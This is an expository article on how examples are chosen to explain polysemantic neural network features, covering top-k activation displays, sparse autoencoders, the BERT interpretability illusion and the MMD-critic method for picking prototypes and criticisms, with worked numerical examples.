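# Choosing representative, atypical and diverse examples to explain polysemantic network features

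## Network features and the examples chosen to show them

Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, consists of explaining features. A feature is a part of a network that responds to each input with a single number, called its activation. To explain a feature, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network, rank them by activation and show the ten or twenty highest. This is called a top-k display, where k is the number of inputs shown. A reader looks for what those inputs have in common and takes that to be the feature's meaning.

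The inputs that activate a feature most strongly may not resemble the others that activate it, and there can be thousands of others. Researchers in explainable AI, the wider effort to make machine learning understandable, have worked on the similar problem of summarizing a large dataset with a few of its members. Some of their methods pick prototypes, which are typical examples. Others add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly, or aim for a varied subset. Applying such methods to features requires knowing what features are, what current displays of them contain, and how a computer can measure whether two inputs are alike.

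### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position. Dashboards from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, show activations token by token. One feature, for example, has activations of 0.831 on "this", 0.562 on a colon and 1.30 on "Top". Each neuron or feature therefore has one activation for every token in a passage, and a tool that ranks whole passages commonly uses the highest.

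Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes them harder to explain. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no property that accounts for this. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and cats and cars are two of its senses.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A sets the pair to (1, 0), concept B to (0, 1) and concept C to (0.7, 0.7). Someone looking only at the first neuron would see it activate for both A and C, which may be unrelated. Later layers receive both values, so the network can still distinguish A from C. But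 when A and B occur together, the pair becomes (1, 1), which looks like a strong activation of C. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, this rarely happens, and the network can represent the third concept with little confusion.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations x from one layer, rewrites it as a longer list a in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from a. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the standard form, which amounts to two lines:

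a = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weight matrices W and the offsets b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁ small. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of a, which pushes the SAE to describe each x with few active entries. Each entry of a is an SAE feature. If no two concepts occur at once, three features suffice for the toy pair of neurons, x₁ and x₂: max(0, x₁ − x₂) is active only for A, max(0, x₂ − x₁) only for B, and max(0, 2.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) only for C.

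Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, warn that in practice a single SAE feature can still respond to several entangled concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, note that earlier work suggested SAEs improve on neurons but did not support this with a quantitative comparison. Anyone explaining neurons or SAE features therefore faces the same problem, and the word "feature" covers both.

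There is also some doubt about how to count a feature's senses. Zhang and colleagues treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. On that view, polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, and a set may look like a mixture only because people have no word for it. In SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found that the feature best corresponding to words beginning with b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A reader could call those a second sense, but Zhang and colleagues interpret the feature as a single, slightly unfamiliar concept, roughly "the letter near the start". No rule for choosing examples can settle such a case, though a good one would at least include "getBean" among the examples.

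### What a feature display contains

The best-known place to look up features is Neuronpedia, an open-source website with more than 50 million searchable features. It also hosts 8.6 million ordinary neurons from ten models, according to its *Introduction*. Its layout derives from dashboards that the AI company Anthropic published for its own SAEs and that Callum McDougall then reproduced in an open-source library.

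One Neuronpedia page covers a feature in layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that concerns the word "dashboard". Two language models have written explanations of the feature, one of which is just "dashboard". Below these, the page lists the next words that the feature makes more likely, headed by "Dashboard" in several spellings, and those that it makes less likely. The page also gives the feature's activation density, 0.003%, and the amount of text that the site searched for examples, 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each.

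The examples are passages with the active tokens highlighted, in a darker shade where activation is higher. A histogram usually accompanies them, showing how often each activation level occurs. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors can also type in their own sentence to see where the feature is active. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, justified this option on the grounds that "maximum activating examples can be misleading". Typing in a sentence is a safeguard only for someone who already suspects a second meaning and knows what to type.

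The machine-written explanations are not an independent check, because they start from the same examples. Neuronpedia describes showing a language model the top activations and asking it what the feature is about. One of the site's newer methods gives the explaining model 24 tokens around the highest activation, plus the ten next words that the feature promotes most. The explaining model is unlikely to mention a sense that is missing from the top examples.

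Some displays also include examples from further down the ranking. One of Stanford NLP's *Concept* pages, each devoted to one feature, shows a block of top activations followed by a block headed "Subsample Interval 1", presumably a band of lower activation as in Anthropic's layout. The extra block is useful because top examples alone can favour one part of a feature's label. The feature on this page has a two-part label, 'repeated phrases or the use of "in"'. Its ten top examples are all questions, and seven of them include the opening of an answer that repeats the question's wording, so they support the first half of the label far better than the second.

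### Ten places for thousands of examples

The more often a feature is active, the more a display of examples leaves out. If density means the share of tokens with a nonzero activation, the "dashboard" feature was active on about 94 of some 3.1 million tokens, and ten examples are a fair sample of those. On Neuronpedia, a feature of Llama-3.3-70B has a density of 0.598% over 1.28 million tokens, so it was active on about 7,650. A feature of a small Gemma model has a density of 1.125% over the 100 million tokens Neuronpedia searched, so it was active on about 1.1 million.

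| Feature | Tokens searched | Density | Active tokens | Share in a display of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 9 | 3.1 million | 0.003% | about 94 | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | 1.28 million | 0.598% | about 7,650 | 0.13% |
| Gemma, 1B, layer 7 | 100.6 million | 1.125% | about 1.1 million | 0.0009% |

Several active tokens can fall in one passage, so there are fewer distinct passages than active tokens. Even so, there are about 2 × 10³² ways to choose ten examples from 7,650 candidates. A selection rule picks one of these sets. The top-k rule picks the set with the largest total activation, regardless of what the examples contain.

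Those ten examples are atypical of the data. Activations are heavily skewed toward zero, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out, so most activating examples are weak and the top ones come from a thin tail. Their method samples across the whole range instead, and other researchers have compared this approach with top-k on real features. The top examples also depend on the text collection. For one neuron of BERT, an older language model, four collections gave conflicting top examples.

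There are three different things that a top-k display can miss, and the cat-and-car neuron can illustrate them all.

A list of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can miss one of its senses. Suppose that 500 pictures of cats activate the neuron at levels between 6 and 10, while cars reach only 5. The first car then ranks 501st, so a display of the top fifty examples omits cars just as a display of the top ten does. Such separation between senses may be common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a study of several language models, found that different concepts activate a neuron at distinct levels with little overlap. A sense that is rare but activates the neuron strongly is a milder problem, because a longer list is more likely to include it.

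A set of example pictures can miss a facet, one of several visibly different forms of a single concept. If all ten pictures show cat faces, the reader will conclude too narrowly that the neuron detects cat faces, and will not expect it to respond to cat legs.

It can also miss an outlier, an activating example that resembles few or no others. This definition doesn't depend on how strongly the example activates the feature, so an outlier can rank at the very top, where a reader may mistake it for a whole sense, or so far down that nobody sees it. It may be noise or a corrupted file. It may also be the collection's only example of something common elsewhere, which would make it the most informative example.

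### Embeddings and kernels

Any rule that takes content into account needs a way to measure how similar two inputs are. The usual starting point is an embedding, a vector that a separate network computes for each input so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used vectors of 768 numbers for photographs and 1,536 numbers for sentences from restaurant and shop reviews.

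Four numbers are enough to show the principle. Take four sentences that might activate a text version of the cat-and-car neuron, and let the coordinates stand for cats, cars, mud and hardware:

- "The cat's whiskers twitched": (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "The cat's paws left prints in the mud": (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- "Mud covered the car's front grille": (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)
- "Lot 4471: one brass doorknob": (0, 0, 0, 1)

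Every vector has length 1, so the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) ranges here from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

| | Whiskers | Paws | Grille | Doorknob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Paws | 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Grille | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Doorknob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two facets of "cat" are close together and the doorknob is an outlier. The row averages, which measure typicality, are 0.45 for the whiskers, 0.54 for the paws, 0.34 for the grille and 0.25 for the doorknob. A rule that picks the single most typical example would choose the paws.

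A kernel is a similarity function that behaves as an inner product, possibly between vectors in another space that need not be computed explicitly. Distances and averages can therefore be worked out from the similarity table alone. For example, the squared distance between whiskers and paws is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The choice of σ therefore partly determines whether two facets count as one kind of thing or two. The similarity between whiskers and paws is 0.82 with σ = 1 and 0.45 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.2 it drops below 0.01, and all four sentences count as unrelated.

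The similarity of 0.36 between paws and grille may be misleading, because it comes entirely from the mud, and the neuron does not respond to mud. An embedding represents what an input is about, which may differ from why the feature was active on it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues raise this objection and propose comparing inputs by what caused the activation. For each input, they list the earlier features and attention heads (parts of the model that carry information between tokens) that contributed to the activation. The similarity of two inputs is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either list. For example, inputs with contributors {p, q, r} and {q, r, s} score 2/4, or 0.5. This measure is also a kernel, so a selection rule that needs only a similarity table can use it in place of an embedding. It takes more computation and requires access to the model's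 internals.

### What the examples are for

Even with a table of similarities, the rule for choosing examples needs a goal. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has 1,000 activating examples: 700 cat faces, 250 cat legs, 45 cars and 5 pictures unlike any of the others. The display has room for ten.

If the examples are chosen in proportion, seven show faces, two or three show legs and at most one shows a car. The reader gets a fair idea of what the neuron usually responds to, but can easily miss that it also responds to cars.

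To cover every kind, the display needs at least one face, one pair of legs and one car, which leaves seven places. This guarantees that cars appear, but the reader can no longer judge how common each kind is, because a single picture may represent 700 others or none. Printing a count beside each example would fix that. It is harder to decide whether each of the five oddities is a kind of its own. If the rule treats them that way, they take up half the display.

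A display of exceptions would begin with those five. It suits someone who already has an explanation and wants to see where it fails, but it would confuse anyone else, because ten exceptions don't show what is typical.

Top-k is not designed for any of these aims, but its examples show where a feature matters most to the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE rebuilds x by adding up its features in proportion to their activations, so a feature contributes eight times as much at activation 8 as at 1. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also consider top-k sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy and unstructured, but see more reason to study the whole range of activations in SAE features.

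## One BERT neuron, four text collections and conflicting top examples

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. They ranked 164,246 questions from the website Quora by how strongly each activated the neuron. The top questions were about songs, such as "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" From these, a reader would conclude that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps questions of that form.

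The researchers then ranked 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia with the same neuron. Three of the top sentences began with a date and were about plans for a football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list looks like good evidence for an interpretation, but someone who had seen only one would have no reason to expect the other two. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

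### Neurons compared with random directions

To find out how common the illusion is, the researchers used the base version of BERT without further training. BERT places a marker in front of every sentence, and its last layer computes 768 numbers for that marker. They used these numbers as the sentence's vector and treated each position in the vector as a neuron. They computed vectors for 624,712 sentences from four collections.

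The activation of a sentence with vector x along a direction v is the inner product ⟨x, v⟩. For neuron 221, v has a 1 in position 221 and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product is the number at that position in x. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which mix all 768 positions with arbitrary weights. Training does not push the network to use such directions. If their top sentences look as meaningful as those of neurons, then meaningful-looking top sentences are poor evidence that a neuron represents something.

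Two annotators from a group of six read each set of ten sentences and looked for a pattern, meaning any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or chosen at random. The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Collection | Sentences | Top ten of a neuron | Top ten of a random direction | Ten random sentences |
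|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia, question-answering passages | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia, random sample | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random directions did as well as neurons, and their patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for random sentences.

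The samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the BERT study has no confidence intervals. If we treat the sets as independent draws, the 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons and 66% to 91% for random directions. The study could therefore have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty points between the two. The interval for random sentences, 5% to 31%, is well below both.

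Each set in the table comes from one collection, so these percentages measure how often a single list looks coherent, not how often a neuron's lists disagree. To measure disagreement, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted the distinct patterns that annotators found for each neuron across the four collections, merging descriptions that meant the same thing. The average was 2.5 patterns per neuron, where a neuron with one consistent meaning would score 1.

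### Where the patterns come from

The researchers trace the illusion to three causes: differences between the collections, clustering of similar sentences, and annotators who see patterns too readily.

The four collections occupy such different regions of BERT's vector space that a linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's collection. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. An invented example with two dimensions and four clusters of sentences can reproduce the illusion. In this example, neuron 1 is the first coordinate and (0.6, 0.8) is a random direction.

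| Cluster | Collection | Position | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Quora | (4, 1) | 4 | 3.2 |
| Algebra | Quora | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.8 |
| Dates | Wikipedia | (2, −1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Places | Wikipedia | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1.0 |

Neuron 1 appears to detect songs on Quora and dates on Wikipedia. The random direction appears to detect algebra on Quora and places on Wikipedia. All four lists of top examples would be coherent whether or not the network uses these directions, because some cluster of similar texts always lies furthest along any direction.

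Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction, and moving along it from any sentence leads to more and more mathematics. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only within the region that one text collection occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, like the songs in the invented example, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

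They looked for directions by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Five bands can be ranked by word frequency in 120 orders, two of which are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Across 915 common words, they found steady trends in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection. BERT's neurons therefore do track something within a collection.

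Only about 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four. This is still far more than the 0.06% expected if a pair's trends in different collections were unrelated, so global concepts do seem to exist. But the words that most often had a steady trend in all four were ones like "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to recognise as a neuron's meaning from a list of ten sentences.

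The evidence that annotators were mostly responding to local clusters is weaker. If a top-ten list is one cluster, its sentences should be about as similar to each other as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The researchers scored the overlap between these two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. Lists with a pattern averaged 0.026 and lists without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but both scores are so close to zero that it is hard to say how much of the illusion is due to clustering.

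The results also depended on the annotators. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, but the table reports only four because it requires both to agree. Someone reading a feature display alone has no second annotator to check the patterns they see.

Unusual sentences also take up a disproportionate share of the lists. The top-ten lists of all 768 neurons on Quora have 7,680 places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric fills 56 of them. The 1% of questions that lie furthest from the others fill 48% of the places. Several neurons had top sentences full of nested quotation marks, and the three Quora questions printed for neuron 221 all contain a quoted song title, so that list may reflect punctuation as much as music. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed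 the most distant 10% of questions, so outliers do not explain all of it.

### Choosing from a wider pool

A selection rule can only pick examples from its pool. If the pool is Quora, a rule that selects typical, atypical or varied examples of neuron 221 will never return one about a character with a walkie-talkie. The examples may give a more balanced picture of what the neuron does on Quora, but a reader could mistake this for what it does in general.

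Searching more text of the same sort helps find rare kinds of input, but not kinds that never occur in that text. A kind of input that turns up about once in a million tokens has a 28% chance of being absent from the 1.28 million tokens that Neuronpedia searched for its Llama-3.3-70B feature, and almost no chance of being absent from 100 million.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several collections. Merging the collections into one pool is not enough if examples are still chosen by top-k activation. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a top-ten list from the merged pair would contain sentences from only one collection.

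A display could instead reserve places for each collection. Ten places split among four collections would give each two or three, but the BERT annotators needed at least three matching sentences to call something a pattern. Four separate lists of ten would be safer, but there would be four times as much to read.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT result. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which may behave more consistently than neurons in general. The researchers searched the Pile, a mixture of many smaller text collections, and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. A pattern that holds across sources is better evidence than one from Quora alone, and the check takes little work. The researchers concede that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all occur in one kind of text.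 They also left activations below the top range for later work, so they could have missed a second meaning at a lower level.

### What a coherent group of examples proves

Neuron 221 is polysemantic by the usual definition because it responds to song questions, dated events and characters emptying their pockets. A random direction can also be polysemantic. So a display that includes all three groups would accurately show what activates the neuron, but would not prove that BERT uses it to represent any of them. As Shi and colleagues note, whether a model uses a direction is a separate, causal question. A description can be accurate on new collections without answering it.

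*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already reported the same observation in image recognition. It compared single units of a network for handwritten digits with random combinations of units. The images that most activated a random combination shared visible features, such as a loop at the lower left, just as those for a single unit did.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers each pass through a nonlinear function separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something. The vector that carries information from layer to layer isn't processed this way, so there is no particular reason for its individual positions to be meaningful. The 768 positions of BERT's final sentence vector are closer to this second case, which is a reason to expect the random-direction result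 for them. The result is therefore a stronger objection to explaining positions in such a vector than to explaining feed-forward neurons.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, also found little meaning in single BERT neurons, without using example texts. They adjusted an artificial input step by step until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible. On average, the real word that most activated a neuron reached only about 3% of that activation. The artificial inputs did not resemble words either. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Inputs came close to words only when the researchers optimized for 250 to 450 neurons together. BERT never receives such artificial inputs in ordinary use, so the 3% figure may exaggerate how much of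 a neuron's behavior real text fails to show.

### Recent language models and SAE features

Every sentence has some activation on BERT's neuron 221, so every collection has a top ten, even if the sentences in it are irrelevant. An SAE feature, by contrast, is inactive on most inputs. If it is inactive on an entire collection, that collection has no top examples to misinterpret.

Descriptions of SAE features still depend on the text used to produce them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested machine-written labels for features of Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. The features had labels describing subject matter and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The rate at which they failed to activate was up to four times as high on a Serbian translation of the sentence as on an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as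 high on Serbian in Cyrillic letters as on the same Serbian text in Latin letters. The factor of four is an upper bound because Karne selected the features partly for being active in English, which gives English an advantage.

This problem is milder than the one with neuron 221. The sets of features active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped by 39% on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences, so many features do seem to follow meaning across languages. Each feature's label names a real subject but doesn't indicate where the feature stops responding to it.

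*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that explanations of a multilingual model's features had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.64. Inputs that fitted an explanation usually activated the feature, but more than a third of the activating inputs did not fit the explanation. The researchers attribute the low recall to top examples that come mostly from one or a few languages.

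*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a case that looks more like the original illusion. In a dataset labelled by country, one feature separated Italian items from others almost perfectly, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The researchers count the description as wrong, though it may have suited the examples it came from. Automated scores also depend on the collection. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that scores for the same features agreed poorly across collections. Some of this disagreement may reflect real specialisation.

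The random-direction objection applies less fully to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. A language model described each feature from up to 15 top examples, and a second model used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90, and SAEs whose output directions had to stay close to random ones averaged 0.88, where random guessing would score 0.5.

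That near-tie is less damaging than it looks because the SAE's encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was still trained. An SAE with a frozen random encoder is a closer parallel to BERT's random directions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Training clearly affects which inputs activate a feature, but a random encoder still produces a fair number of features that a reader would accept as meaningful.

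Features of an untrained language model can also seem meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. In the larger models, descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained originals. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers instead fed a model fresh noise for every token. Much of the apparent meaning thus came from regularities in the text, which persist even in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. However, the features of random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

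Tests that don't depend on a reader's impression of the examples show a clearer difference between trained and random features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with human annotations of bird photographs and everyday scenes, and found that matching scores were much lower for untrained SAEs and random activations. Shi and colleagues describe a causal test on a known circuit in a language model, in which researchers tried to change the model's output by editing a few features. SAEs with frozen random output directions did much worse than trained ones.

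## MMD-critic: choosing prototypes and the points they miss

Suppose a researcher has collected a feature's activating examples from a suitable range of texts and has room to show ten. One option is to ignore activation from this point on and choose the few examples that best represent the whole collection. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed a two-stage method for this, MMD-critic, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. It first picks prototypes whose mix of content matches that of the data as closely as possible, then picks criticisms, which are examples from where the match is worst. The criticisms are included because people tend to over-generalize from typical examples, and a few exceptions may correct them.

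The researchers developed MMD-critic for datasets such as photo collections, but it also works on a network feature's activating examples because its only input is a table of similarities.

### Comparing two sets by their average similarities

MMD-critic uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how badly a set of prototypes matches the data. Let φ(x) be the vector that the kernel k implicitly assigns to example x, so that k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. The MMD is the distance between the average vector of the n data points and the average vector of the m prototypes.

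The squared distance between two vectors a and b is ⟨a, a⟩ − 2⟨a, b⟩ + ⟨b, b⟩, and the inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products. For data x₁ … xₙ and prototypes z₁ … zₘ, this gives

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The three terms are the average similarity within the data, twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, and the average similarity within the prototypes. Each average includes all pairs, even those that pair a point with itself.

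We can calculate MMD² by hand for the four sentences about whiskers, paws, a grille and a doorknob. The sixteen entries in their similarity table average 0.395. The paws sentence has an average similarity of 0.54 to the data, so using it as the only prototype gives MMD² = 0.395 − 2 × 0.54 + 1 = 0.315. Using the doorknob sentence instead gives 0.895, a much worse match.

The kernel determines which differences between the two sets MMD can detect. With the plain inner product, as here, φ(x) is the embedding itself, and MMD compares only the average embeddings of the two sets. A prototype halfway between two groups could then give an MMD of zero while resembling neither group. The Gaussian kernel avoids this because its MMD is zero only when the two sets have the same distribution.

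The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition, which Szabó (2017) gives in lecture slides. A function that assigns a number to each input has one average over the data and another over the prototypes. MMD is the largest difference between these two averages that any function within a size limit can produce. The function that produces it is the witness function, which MMD-critic uses to find criticisms.

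### Picking prototypes one at a time

The average similarity within the data is the same whichever prototypes one picks. Minimizing MMD² is therefore equivalent to maximizing

J = 2 × (average similarity of prototypes to data) − (average similarity among prototypes)

The first term rewards typical examples and the second penalizes examples that repeat one another.

MMD-critic uses a greedy search because there are far too many possible sets to try them all. At each step, it adds the example that gives the highest J together with those already chosen, until the set is large enough. It never removes an example. The table shows J for each possible choice among the four sentences.

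| Already chosen | Add whiskers | Add paws | Add grille | Add doorknob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 | **0.08** | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Paws | 0.09 | | 0.20 | **0.29** |
| Paws, doorknob | 0.32 | | **0.34** | |

The search ends with the paws, the doorknob and the grille, which score 0.34. The best set of three is the whiskers, the grille and the doorknob, which have nothing in common and score 0.36. The search cannot reach that set because it starts with the paws sentence, which is the best choice on its own. The doorknob does well only because it makes up a quarter of the data.

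To see what the score favours, suppose we have 1,000 photographs of dogs: 570 outdoors, 380 indoors, 49 in costume and one corrupted file. To keep the arithmetic simple, let two photographs have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum, over the four kinds, of the squared difference between a kind's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. To choose five prototypes, the greedy search picks three outdoor dogs and two indoor dogs, which gives an MMD² of about 0.004.

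MMD-critic selects prototypes roughly in proportion to each group's share of the data, so small groups get none. As a rough guide, when it selects m prototypes, a group gets its first once its share exceeds 1/(2m), which is 5% for ten prototypes.

An extra prototype can also make the match worse, because every prototype counts equally. In the dog example, MMD² rises from 0.014 with three prototypes to 0.022 with four, because two outdoor and two indoor dogs are further from the true proportions than two outdoor dogs and one indoor dog. ProtoDash, a later method, lets prototypes have different weights.

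The similarity table can become too large when a feature is frequently active. The Llama-3.3-70B feature with about 7,650 active tokens would need a table of 58 million entries, and the Gemma feature with 1.1 million active tokens would need more than a trillion. For the Gemma feature, a researcher would have to select examples from a random sample of the tokens, which could leave out rare kinds of input.

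### When the guarantee for greedy search holds

Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. They use a 1978 theorem that guarantees this for any score with three properties: the empty set scores 0, adding an item never lowers the score (monotone), and an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it (submodular).

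J does not have these properties in general. In the four-sentence example, adding the doorknob first lowers the score from 0 to −0.50, but adding it after the paws raises the score by 0.21.

Szabó lists a set of conditions on the kernel that are meant to be sufficient:

- no similarity is negative
- every point has the same similarity to itself, K
- each point's similarities to all the others add up to less than K
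- no two different points have a similarity above K/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

For 1,000 points, the last limit is about a billionth of K. With a Gaussian kernel, every pair would have to be more than 6.4σ apart, so one passage that appears twice in slightly different forms would break the condition. Szabó's derivation also gives a looser limit that depends on the number of prototypes. For ten prototypes out of 1,000 points, this limit is about 0.0007 times K, which requires pairs to be more than about 3.8σ apart. Activating examples of one feature are rarely that dissimilar, since most of them usually have something in common.

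As Szabó points out, a small enough σ satisfies the conditions for any set of distinct points. But the kernel then treats all examples as unrelated, so there is no reason to prefer one prototype to another. If different points have no similarity and K is 1, every set of m prototypes scores exactly 2/n − 1/m, which is −0.098 for any ten out of 1,000. If similarities go up to the billionth limit, the best and worst sets of ten differ by at most about three billionths.

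The minus sign also leaves a gap in the argument. The empty set scores 0, so adding the first prototype makes the score negative, which means the score is not monotone. A guarantee of 63% of the best score makes no sense when the best score is negative. The formulas behind the limits divide by the number of prototypes already chosen, so they do not cover the first choice. Counting only the improvement after the first prototype would repair the theorem, but it would still apply to data where the choice of prototypes hardly matters.

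The conditions are not necessary, and greedy search may do well on data that violate them, as it did with the four sentences. For data with real clusters, greedy search is a reasonable heuristic, but the 63% figure is weak evidence of its quality.

### Criticisms and the witness function

Once MMD-critic has its prototypes, it computes the witness function at every remaining point:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

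A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) had used this function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data, and MMD-critic does the same with the prototypes as the model.

The criticisms are the set C that maximizes

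Σ |f(x)| + log det K_C

where the sum is over the points in C and K_C is the table of similarities among them. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the chosen points become more alike, so the second term favours variety. MMD-critic again searches greedily. Szabó notes that this score is submodular, but adding a point can lower it, so the 63% guarantee does not carry over.

With the five prototypes from the dog example, the witness function takes these values:

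| Kind of photograph | Share of data | Share of prototypes | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 57% | 60% | −0.03 |
| Indoors | 38% | 40% | −0.02 |
| In costume | 4.9% | 0% | 0.049 |
| Corrupted file | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001 |

The first criticism is a dog in costume, which is what a reader would want. The corrupted file is the most isolated point in the collection, but it has the smallest witness value because it resembles only itself and is one of 1,000 points. In a dataset of n points, a point unlike any other has a witness value of 1/n if its similarity to itself is 1, so the value falls as the dataset grows. The costumed dogs score higher because there are 49 of them. A high witness value therefore suggests a neglected group, and a method for finding outliers would rank these photographs differently.

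The absolute value can also mislead readers who expect a criticism to be an exception, because it can select a sentence that closely resembles a prototype. Suppose the paws sentence is the only prototype for the four sentences. The witness is 0.25 for the doorknob, −0.02 for the grille and −0.35 for the whiskers. The first criticism would be the whiskers, the sentence most similar to the prototype, because showing only the paws sentence over-represents cats. Williamson and Henderson (2020), in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, describe criticisms as the points with the largest witness values, with no absolute value. Under that rule, the doorknob would come first. Printing the witness's sign beside each criticism would also help.

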